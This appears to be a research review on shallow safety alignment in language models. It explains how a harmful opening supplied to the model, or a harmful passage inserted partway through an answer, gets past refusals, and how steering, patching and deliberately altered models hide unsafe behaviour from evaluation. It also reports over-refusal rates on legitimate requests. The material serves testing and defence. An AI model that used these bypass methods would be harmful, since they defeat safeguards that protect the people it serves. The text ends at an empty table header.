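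Models from 2025 had the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested openings from tens to thousands of tokens long. On a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, a 25-token opening cut the refusal rate of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, from nearly 100% to below 10%. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens. Extra training in turning back moved the point of failure further into the answer but did not remove it. A version of Gemma-2-9B with this training refused between 47% and 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

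Zhang and colleagues measured refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot", so subtracting these refusal rates from 100% does not give the rate of harmful responses. A model that changed the subject without using such a phrase, or refused only after 60 tokens, would count as not refusing. The very low refusal rates therefore probably overstate how often the continuation was harmful, though the search method seems unlikely to explain most of the fall from nearly 100% to below 10%.

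The 2026 papers on the subject mostly test small open models released between 2023 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest large ones. A company considering a recent model should run the test itself. It should tell the judge to grade only the text the model adds, because the supplied opening is already harmful and could determine the grade. If a hosted service doesn't let customers write the start of the model's reply, the company can't run the test, but its own software can't cause this failure on that service either.

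### Why training changes the first tokens most

In 2023, before the depth measurements, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it what format to use when interacting with users. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues then found, outside the context of safety, that aligned and base models become more alike as an answer gets longer. Qi and colleagues present their work as concrete evidence for the hypothesis, but their finding is narrower, since a model could have shallow refusals and still have learned much else from its later training.

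The researchers' explanation starts with the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with instructions for a crime and then refuse halfway through, so supervised fine-tuning has no examples of stopping a harmful answer once it has started. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer and so has little chance to learn to recover from one.

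In preference optimisation, the rejected answer is often a complete harmful one, yet training mainly makes its early tokens less likely, not its later ones. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this to what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of language models to carry on in whatever direction a text has already taken. Once a refusal or a harmful answer is under way, the base model already predicts the next tokens confidently, and training barely changes confident predictions.

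Supervised fine-tuning shows the effect most simply. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a refusal, but gives "fulfill" a probability of 0.9 after "I cannot". The gradient is then proportional to 0.95 for the first word and 0.1 for the later one. Lyu and colleagues prove that if late tokens are almost certain, their probabilities stay close to the base model's throughout training, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

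Real text is less predictable than the proof assumes. The team measured the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5, far from 1. At 0.5, the training signal is still half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why later tokens get a weaker signal, but it doesn't show that the signal vanishes.

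Young reaches a stronger conclusion from a different starting point that better suits reinforcement learning. Suppose a scorer gives each complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1. Let *h*ₜ be the expected score over all the ways the model might continue after writing *t* tokens. Young proves that position *t* contributes to training only to the extent that the choice of token there changes *h*ₜ. Its contribution is the covariance between *h*ₜ and the gradient of the log-probability of the token at that position.

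In a simple example, a model opens with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The expected harm is 0.01 after "Sorry" and 0.95 after "Sure", whatever the model writes next. The training signal is therefore strong at the first token and exactly zero at every later one. Young calls the last position at which harm is still undecided the "harm horizon". On this account, shallow training is the best solution to the objective that developers set, so more data or better optimisation won't deepen it. Developers would have to change the objective, for instance by penalising the model wherever it fails to turn back from a harmful answer.

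An experiment by Lyu and colleagues supports that prediction. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat additional ordinary safety training, on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it still gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time after a 25-token harmful opening. When they instead trained the same model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, the rate was 3.8%.

The weak point in Young's argument is the sharp horizon. The expected harm depends on how the current model would continue, so a model that sometimes turns back from a harmful answer has no sharp horizon and receives some training signal at later positions. The zero signal is best read as a limiting case, in which a model that never recovers gets no training in recovery. Young also leaves out conversations of several messages, in which a model can partly comply and then refuse in its next reply.

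Bach and colleagues give a third explanation, that the training signal weakens along the answer. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that govern them get feedback from many places, while a late token affects little beyond itself. This is plausible. They also argue that later tokens depend on longer chains of computation that dilute the signal, but this is harder to accept because attention in a transformer connects each position directly to all earlier ones. Their falling KL curve doesn't favor this explanation over the other two, which predict the same curve.

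All of these explanations can be partly true, since they concern different stages of training. They disagree most about whether the beginning of an answer is special. Young argues that training concentrates wherever the harm is decided, which need not be at the start. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Using a token-by-token KL analysis, they found that the training mainly affected that short deliberation, and that supplying the decision to refuse produced a safe reply in every case, even before training. If a model reasons before it answers, a tester who looks only at the first few tokens of the reply could therefore miss the main effect of the safety training.

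Ma and colleagues conclude that shallowness can be useful because developers then have one short passage to train well. That seems reasonable when the model always writes the passage itself. It is less reassuring for the bank, whose drafting tool could start the model directly on the reply and skip the deliberation.

### Disturbances later in an answer

If models continue in whatever direction the text has taken, a harmful turn should be dangerous anywhere in an answer. Park and Kim (2026) make this argument in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*. They found that inserting a few tokens at any point in an answer can substantially change how safely the model continues, and they treat the weakness of the first few tokens as a special case of this broader vulnerability. They also tested a common internal measure of refusal, how closely a model's internal states match its refusal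 direction, and found that it doesn't predict how well the model withstands such insertions.

Lyu and colleagues let a model's refusal run for a while, then inserted a short harmful passage. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B both went on to write harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Even a 10-token passage could be enough.

The team then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and compared the harmful-response rates:

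| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Turning back from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Turning back from passages inside a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The second row matters most for testing. A model that has learned to recover from a bad opening fails only 3.8% of the time on a test of short openings, but almost five times as often when the same amount of harmful text appears inside a refusal. Training on insertions carried over to openings better than the reverse, though at 100 tokens it did no better on openings than training on openings did.

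A test can also understate the problem if its harmful openings are no longer than those used in training. After training on openings of 50 harmful tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time when the test openings also had 50 tokens and 20.6% of the time when they had 75.

Text the model didn't write can end up in the middle of an answer even when nobody is attacking the bank's assistant. The drafting tool might paste a standard paragraph into a half-finished reply, or an employee might rewrite a few sentences of a draft and ask the model to continue. The bank should therefore test the assistant by inserting harmful passages of several lengths, both at the start of a reply and partway through one. If the developer says how long the harmful passages in its safety training were, some of the bank's test passages should be longer.

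## Examining how refusal works inside the model

A refusal test covers only the requests the tester thought of, however many openings and inserted passages it includes. A company that holds the weights, as the bank does, can also record what the model computes between reading a request and answering it. The record might show that fine-tuning has weakened refusal even if no test request has yet received a harmful answer. It might also show whether a model that answered a harmful request had detected the harm. Researchers have methods for checking both but disagree about how well the results predict behaviour.

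### The refusal direction

A language model is a stack of layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token in the text (4,096 in this model), which is the model's internal state at that token and layer.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced a simple way to find refusal in these states. The researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the internal state at the same layer and position each time, and averages each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

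*r* = *m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless)

Suppose the internal state has only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the states (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average (5, 4). Two harmless ones produce (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average (2, 0). The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8).

The researcher scores a new request along this direction by multiplying the two numbers in its state by 0.6 and 0.8, respectively, and adding the results. A request with the state (4, 3) scores 4.8. This is closer to the harmful average of 6.2 than to the harmless average of 1.2, so the model will probably refuse the request. If the same request produces the state (3, 1) after fine-tuning, it scores 2.6, which is closer to the harmless average.

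The 2024 paper also showed that the direction influences refusal and isn't merely correlated with it. When the team added the direction to a model's internal states, the model refused harmless instructions.

A single direction is still an approximation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague requests or of tasks the model couldn't do. If the bank computed its direction from requests about weapons, it might miss a change in how the model protects customer data.

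### Activation patching

Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's state separately. Activation patching tests how much one of these parts, or a whole layer, contributes to a refusal. The researcher runs the model on a harmful request, replaces that part's activity with its activity on a harmless request, lets the later computation run normally, and checks whether the refusal changes.

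Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measure the change with a refusal score *L*, which is the model's raw score for the likeliest refusing token minus its raw score for the likeliest complying one. The effect of a part is

(*L*(patched) − *L*(harmful)) / (*L*(harmless) − *L*(harmful))

Suppose *L* is 6 on the harmful request and −4 on the harmless one. If replacing one MLP's activity lowers *L* from 6 to 1, the effect is −5/−10, or 0.5, which means the MLP accounts for half the difference. If the replacement instead raises *L* to 8, the effect is −0.2, which means the MLP's original activity was suppressing refusal.

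Researchers can also intervene by adding something to the model's internal state. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 cases in which a model refused one form of a statement but not a reworded form that meant the same. Adding back the difference between the model's internal states for the two forms restored the refusal in 12 of them. The team chose these cases because they showed the mismatch, so the result identifies a cause in those cases but does not show how common the mismatch is.

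### Three ways to teach refusal

Nguyen and colleagues used these tools to ask whether the training method affects how a model refuses. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways, with matched settings:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
- Reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the examples first explain why a request is safe or harmful.
- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

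The two SFT versions used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from the same collection as the safety prompts. ORPO's results may therefore partly reflect this difference in data.

To measure harmful responses, the team used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 420 requests from StrongREJECT, 60 of them plain and the rest disguised in six ways. To measure over-refusal, the team searched for refusal phrases in the answers to 250 legitimate but alarming-sounding requests from XSTest.

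| Model | Training | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
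| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT did badly on both harmful responses and over-refusal. Llama answered nearly half the disguised harmful requests and refused most of the legitimate ones, which suggests it had learned to react to alarming words. Adding reasoning to the same prompts reduced over-refusal in all three models and cut harmful responses on StrongREJECT, but it made little difference on WildJailbreak. ORPO had the lowest harmful-response rates, though on StrongREJECT its lead over reasoning SFT in Qwen is within the margin of error. Models trained with ORPO also refused about a third of the legitimate requests.

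None of the nine trained models would meet the bank's 2% limits for both errors. The results are useful for comparing the methods, but they don't show how finished commercial models would perform, since 4,000 safety prompts is a small number (the Olmo 3 team used about 90,000).

### A widespread signal from a few working parts

Next, the team measured the length of the refusal direction at every layer. Because internal states grow from layer to layer, the team divided each length by the average length of the states at that layer. In Llama and Qwen, the normalized length after SFT and ORPO peaked in layers 22–27 and 22–30 respectively, then declined. After reasoning SFT, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. The pattern in Gemma was less regular, with two clusters of high values after reasoning SFT. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions resembled each other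 more than either resembled the reasoning SFT direction.

After reasoning SFT, the refusal signal was present in many layers, but patching showed that a few components accounted for most of the effect. In Llama, a single MLP at layer 31 had an effect of 0.90. In Gemma, one MLP had an effect of −0.44 and another 0.25, while the attention heads tested had almost none. These results don't support the idea that reasoning training makes refusal harder to break by spreading it over the model.

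Refusal was spread most evenly across the model in Gemma after plain SFT or ORPO, where every part tested had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47. But the SFT version fulfilled 31.0% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and refused 36.0% of legitimate requests.

Several refusal-related features in a model may not back each other up. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found models in which refusal had a single point of failure despite this apparent redundancy. Finding out whether the features are real backups requires testing them by intervention, not just counting them.

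### Why no method had all three properties

Nguyen and colleagues want safety training to produce three things together: refusal that doesn't depend on a few parts of the model, safety that can increase without a loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, local changes. They tested the second and third by steering, which here means adding a multiple of the refusal direction to the model's internal states as it runs. They also tracked accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

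Results varied more by model than by training method. Llama's accuracy after SFT fell from 35.5% to 16.5% with mild steering and to zero with stronger steering. Guessing on four-option questions would score 25%, so at zero the model was no longer producing usable answers. In Gemma after reasoning SFT, steering cut harmful responses on a WildJailbreak sample from 36.0% to 17.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged. In Qwen after SFT, steering cut these responses from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy fell from 59.0% to 30.0%. Changing one attention head at a time did little in Gemma and made Llama repeat a single word.

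The team thinks each method falls short in some way. Reasoning SFT is partly correctable, but its refusals depend on a few parts of the model, and its written deliberation makes every answer slower and more expensive. ORPO spread refusal evenly in Gemma, but the resulting model refused too much, and a correction aimed at that problem only reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%.

The finding is based on observations of nine small models, with one steering run per result. Part of it may be unavoidable, however. If one small change can correct a model's refusals, then refusal depends on whatever that change affects, so the first and third properties conflict almost by definition. The evidence on the second property is weaker, because the team counts ORPO's over-refusal as a failure to keep safety and ability separate, even though steering hardly affected Gemma's MMLU accuracy after ORPO.

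The measurements were also somewhat unstable. When the team ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under the same conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. A company that deploys a mixture-of-experts model also can't simply repeat the patching analysis, because such models send each token through only some of their MLPs, and an effect may come from one expert among many.

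### Where refusal sits

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied some of the weights from a safety-trained model into a version with the same architecture but no safety training, then counted how many refusals transferred. This method changes the model's weights, whereas patching changes its activity for one run.

Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that RealSafe-R1-7B refused and its unaligned counterpart answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, compared with 8 for all the attention weights. Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 legitimate requests, compared with 2 for attention. But MLPs hold about seven times as many weights as attention in this architecture, so some of the gap may come from replacing more of the model.

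Among blocks of four MLP layers, layers 8–11 had the strongest effect, with 13 refusals out of 100, but this was not clearly different from the 11 for layers 20–23. A search that added one block at a time gives better evidence, since it picked layers 8–11 first in all six combinations of two model pairs and three sets of requests. In one of the six, however, no single block restored any refusals, so a tie-break decided the choice.

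The blocks' effects also weren't additive. On one set of 30 requests, the best six blocks restored 24 refusals, while all seven restored only 19. Adding weights from a safer model can therefore make a model refuse less, which is a risk for any company that plans to merge models.

Nguyen and colleagues found the largest effects in late layers, which seems to conflict with the finding for layers 8–11, but the two teams tested different things. Copying weights shows which trained changes can transfer refusal to another model, while patching shows which activity refusal depends on just before the model answers. A middle layer could help identify a request as harmful, and a late layer could then produce the refusal. A company can't use either result to determine which layers to protect in a model that nobody has examined.

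### Recognising harm and refusing it

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference of means between the two kinds of request can mix up harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

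At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal states were similar for harmful requests whether or not it went on to refuse them. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse, so those for harmful requests it would answer resembled those for harmless requests.

The team then asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Pushing its internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction, which can make a model refuse, generally did not change the answer. *HARC* (2026) also found that the two directions separate in certain layers across five model families.

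The most useful result for a company comes from models deliberately fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that the internal signals of harmfulness in these models had barely changed. Such a model can still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuses them. If the bank's adapted model showed the same pattern, the bank would have reason to restore the link between these signals and refusal before retraining the model to recognize fraud. The bank could also use the signals to monitor the assistant while it is in use.

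However, the harmfulness direction needs careful checking. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed one for each of 75 training runs and found that in 71 of them, the last token of the instruction explained the direction's readings. If most of a company's harmful examples end in a full stop and most of its harmless ones end in a question mark, the direction may detect punctuation rather than harmfulness. The harmful and harmless examples should match in length, form and ending.

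### Whether internal measures predict safety

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a safety score that doesn't require the model to generate answers. They take refusal directions from the official release of a model and use cosine similarity to measure how closely a modified version's internal states match them. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the state and is 1 for a perfect match. In the two-number example, the request's similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.82 after fine-tuning.

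The team reads the states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, for 11 harmful requests and 11 disguised versions of them. The drop in average similarity from the official release, rescaled using variants with known harmful-response rates, gives a number *d*. A *d* of about 1 is typical of a variant that fulfils most harmful requests. The score is

100 / (1 + exp(5(*d* − 0.75)))

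With no drop the score is 97.7, and with a *d* of 1 it is 22.3.

The score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that models did not fulfil, across 18 variants of Llama, Gemma and Qwen that the team had not used for calibration. It ranked pairs of variants correctly 83% of the time.

Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Park and Kim's finding that such alignment doesn't predict resistance to text inserted into an answer, because the two teams predicted different outcomes. Huang and colleagues compared the state before the answer with what the model did when it wrote the whole answer without inserted text. A model with shallow safety training can be firmly set to refuse at the end of the prompt but have little tendency to return to refusing later in the answer.

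Other work suggests that a model's internal state predicts more than the opening words. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied only the unrelated context around a disguised attack. The model's resistance rose and fell with the position of its internal state along a refusal-related axis, though the paper does not establish that the position caused the change. Where researchers measure this state also matters. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports that earlier signs of refusal often persist inside a model even when an attack has suppressed them at the end of the prompt.

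The correlation of 0.934 probably overstates how well the score would work in ordinary business use. The variants included models whose makers had deliberately removed or weakened refusals. Those changes are easier to detect than the slight damage that benign fine-tuning might do. Within the Gemma family, the evidence that the score ranks variants correctly was weak.

The score is also relative to the official release, which gets 97.7 regardless of its faults. Google's official Gemma model fulfilled 23.0% of the harmful requests in the team's test, while one modified version that matched the refusal directions less well fulfilled only 7.6%. Huang and colleagues say the score is not a probability of safety and recommend using it to decide which versions need closer testing.

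Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They built three small models that refused harmful requests normally but complied when their internal states were slightly disturbed in a specific way. On direct harmful requests, these models were at least as safe as the original models. A classifier that read internal states and separated refusals from compliant answers almost perfectly also produced the same result for these models as for the originals.

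Only intervention exposed the difference between the altered and original models. Small, targeted disturbances produced harmful answers to 54–86% of requests in the altered models and 3–48% in the originals, while random disturbances of the same size had little effect. Activation patching also worked as an audit. Copying internal states from the altered Llama model into the original raised the original's harmful-response rate from 2% to 55%.

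These models show that such a weakness can exist, but not that it is common. In a survey of four released models with safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B had a statistically clear weakness of this kind, and it was much milder than in these models. The team did not test whether ordinary compression would expose or remove the weakness.

### What the bank may conclude

An internal score is most useful for comparing versions of one model. If the score falls after a quarterly retraining, the bank has good reason to test that version first, and perhaps to retrain it with a method that preserves the refusal direction. For five Llama variants, Huang and colleagues took about 15 minutes to compute the scores, compared with 48 minutes to generate and judge answers. For a single variant, scoring saved less than 30 seconds. These times exclude the work of finding calibration models and measuring their harmful-response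 rates, so a bank with only one model to check may do just as well to generate and judge answers.

An unchanged score doesn't show that the new version is safe. The bank allows the harmful-response rate to rise by at most one percentage point, and the published results give no evidence that the score can detect a change that small. The score also doesn't cover letters the model wrongly declines to summarise, or replies that the drafting tool has already begun.

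Patching supports a narrower but firmer conclusion, that a particular part of this model affects refusal on the requests tested. The bank would have to check again after the next fine-tuning. If a vendor offers a chart of refusal signals across many layers as proof of deep safety, the bank should ask what happened when somebody intervened on those layers, and how often the model then gave a harmful answer.

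## Training a model to refuse more deeply

If the bank's candidate model fails a test that supplies the start of a harmful answer, anyone with access to the weights, whether the developer, a vendor or the bank, can train it further before the bank adapts it. The training can be short and cheap. It is harder to get suitable data and to keep the model from refusing legitimate work.

### Teaching a model to turn back

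Ordinary safety data pairs a harmful request with a refusal. A safety recovery example inserts the beginning of a harmful answer between the two. After a request for a fake invoice, the answer might start "First, copy the supplier's logo and", then break off with "I can't help with making a fake invoice." The model learns to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun.

Qi and colleagues built 256 of these examples for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each has a harmful request *x*, a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. The model itself wrote the refusals, and a copy that had lost its safeguards wrote the harmful answers. To keep the model useful, the team added harmless requests *x*′ from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, each with the model's original answer *y*. Training minimised

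0.2 × average of −log *P*(*r* | *x*, first *k* tokens of *h*) + 0.8 × average of −log *P*(*y* | *x*′)

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely after *k* tokens of harmful text. The second stays low as long as the model answers harmless requests as before. *k* was 0 in half the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and a random number from 1 to 100 in the other half.

The loss covers the refusal but not the harmful opening. A company that copies the method should check that its software leaves the opening out of the loss, because a loss over the whole answer would also train the model to write harmful openings.

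The training run was small. Each step used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, so ten passes over the safety data took 160 steps on a machine with four GPUs. A company that trains this way has the awkward task of producing and storing several hundred harmful answers.

The training cut the harmful-response rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of the answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the first 40 were. Without a supplied opening, the rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% when the team sampled answers under many different settings. It only about halved, from 36.5% to 18.4%, against strings of text that a computer had optimised to provoke harmful answers.

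The model lost little usefulness. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.3 points. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

The team also fine-tuned both versions of the model afterwards and measured the harmful-response rate again:

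| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Qi and colleagues call the improvement slight, although it looks larger in the first row. However, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps of fine-tuning brought the original model down to 3.8% on the summaries without any recovery training, so much of the apparent benefit is available with a simpler change. The last row shows that recovery training does not stop somebody who wants to remove the refusals. Defending against that requires training against changes to the weights.

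### How deep to train

The longest opening in the training data largely determines how far the protection reaches. Qi and colleagues varied it and measured harmful responses after openings of different lengths:

| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens supplied | 40 tokens supplied | 160 tokens supplied | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 41.8% | 40.0% | 50.9% |
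| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% | 50.1% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5% |

A model trained on five-token openings would pass a five-token test but fail a longer one badly. Lengthening the training openings from 5 tokens to 100 lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4 points. Putting a harmful opening in every safety example, instead of half of them, lowered the rate at 160 tokens from 6.7% to 5.2% and the AlpacaEval score by another 0.8 points.

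Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, look for a theoretical answer. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here a state is the text so far, and some states are refusals. Each training step *t* makes the model more likely to stay in a refusal state, by an amount proportional to *αγ*ᵗ, where *α* is the learning rate and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The chance of leaving the refusal state falls below *δ* if the learning rate is high enough and the number of steps *T* satisfies

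*T* > log(*δ*(1 − *γ*)) / log *γ* − 1

With *δ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.9, this gives 65 steps.

The formula gives how long to train under these assumptions, but not how many tokens deep the examples should go, which is what a developer needs to know. The assumptions are also strong. One is that a model never leaves a refusal once it has begun one, but Lyu and colleagues got harmful answers more than 75% of the time by inserting a harmful passage into a refusal. In the paper's worked example, the probability of staying in the refusal state would rise above 1 without rescaling.

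Its experiments are more useful than the formula. Kao and colleagues rotated the segments of each training answer so that the refusal appeared in every position in turn. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average safety score was 0.42 after ordinary refusal training, 0.46 after recovery training and 0.61 with rotation. The scores came from a judge model with only 1 billion parameters, and the team did not thoroughly test the models' usefulness. The later conference version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports improvements in six models and finds that combining several models can make up for shallower training in each, though a company would have to pay to run all of them.

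The measured results are the better guide for the bank. If its drafting tool supplies up to 60 tokens, the training openings should be well over 60 tokens long.

### Changing the objective at every position

Young, who argued that standard training gives no signal once an answer's harmfulness is settled, proposes adding a penalty for each position at which the model fails to turn back. Training would minimise

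*λ* × expected harm + *μ* × Σ *γ*ᵗ⁻¹(1 − *R*ₜ) + divergence from the base model

Here *R*ₜ is the probability that the next token begins a recovery, such as "Sorry", averaged over harmful openings the developer chose. The number *μ* sets how strong the penalty is, and *γ* sets how quickly it fades over the course of the answer.

Once harm is settled, the best solution multiplies the base model's odds of turning back by *e* to the power *μγ*ᵗ⁻¹. Suppose the base model turns back with a probability of 0.01. With *μ* = 5 and no fading (*γ* = 1), the odds rise about 148-fold, which raises the probability to 60%. With *γ* = 0.99, the probability at the hundredth token is only 6%. If the base model's probability is 0.0001, the penalty raises it to just 1.5% even without fading. The method therefore gives the least protection where the base model is least likely to turn back, which is often deep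 in a harmful answer.

Young offers the penalty as a theoretical justification for recovery examples and reports no experiments. The two would probably train a model differently. If a model currently turns back to refusing with probability *p*, the penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of doing so is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), while a recovery example's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.01, the recovery example's gradient is 100 times larger. The penalty also rewards only a single token, so a model could write "Sorry" and then continue the harmful answer.

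According to the theory, changing behaviour at more token positions means moving the model further from the base model, which may reduce its fluency or knowledge. Young also points out that stopping partway through an answer can be worse than finishing it and adding context.

Bach and colleagues take a different approach, which they call targeted completion. It uses the base model to find what safety training left unfinished. At each position in a harmful answer, the method compares the two models' raw scores for every token and picks the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned one. The loss is

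divergence from a teacher + weight × sum of the squared scores of those 100 tokens

The teacher's score for each token is 1.2 times the aligned model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the changes from safety training. A token that scores 4 in the aligned model and 1 in the base model scores 4.6 in the teacher.

The team used 330 harmful requests with answers, plus ordinary mathematics problems to preserve the models' abilities. When the opening of the response was supplied, the harmful-response rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-2.5-7B improved less, from 85.9% to 44.3%. MMLU scores changed by less than one point. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 0.5% with this method and 0.8% with recovery examples, so the added complexity gained little there. The method also requires the base model's weights, which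 some developers don't publish.

The reason it works is not entirely clear, because squaring the scores pushes them towards zero and so makes a token with a negative score more likely.

*Beyond Surface Alignment*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, removes the refusal direction from the model's internal states at random during training, so the model has to learn to rebuild its refusal without it. Any-Depth Alignment, a method by Zhang and colleagues, needs no further training. Safety training ties refusal closely to the markers that open the assistant's turn, so the serving software inserts those markers again partway through an answer to prompt the model to reconsider. This takes little extra computation, but the protection disappears if someone runs the model with different software.

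### Training on reasons

A model can learn to refuse at any point in its response and still judge requests by their wording. In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 in a similar way.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested whether ordinary refusals depend on reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Classifiers trained to separate safe from unsafe answers were nearly 100% accurate in every layer. Those trained to separate true from false answers to reasoning questions were about 50% accurate, the level of guessing, in the first 11 layers and passed 60% only in later layers.

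The team then switched off the 10% of heads in those early layers that seemed most useful for reasoning. Accuracy on the reasoning task fell to about 50% throughout, while accuracy on the safety task stayed close to 100%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse without understanding why a request is harmful.

The experiment supports part of that conclusion, since the model can evidently recognise plainly harmful text without those heads. But the reasoning task was much harder to begin with, and almost any damage to a model will show first on the harder task. The heads also came from layers where accuracy was near chance, so some may have ranked highly by luck.

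Their training method has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that contain written reasoning followed by an answer, for both harmful and ordinary requests. In the second, it writes several answers to each of a set of disguised harmful requests. A judge model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the two together. The team pairs answers whose overall scores differ enough and minimises

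*w*₁ × (DPO loss on the reasoning) + *w*₂ × (DPO loss on the final answer)

The weights add up to 1 and are proportional to the differences in harmfulness. If the rejected response's reasoning is 2 points more harmful than the preferred one's, and its final answer is 6 points more harmful, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. This focuses the correction on the part that went wrong. About 15% of the failures after the first stage were mismatches, in which sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one.

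The harmful-response rates below are averages over SORRY-Bench requests in their original form and under 20 kinds of disguise:

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
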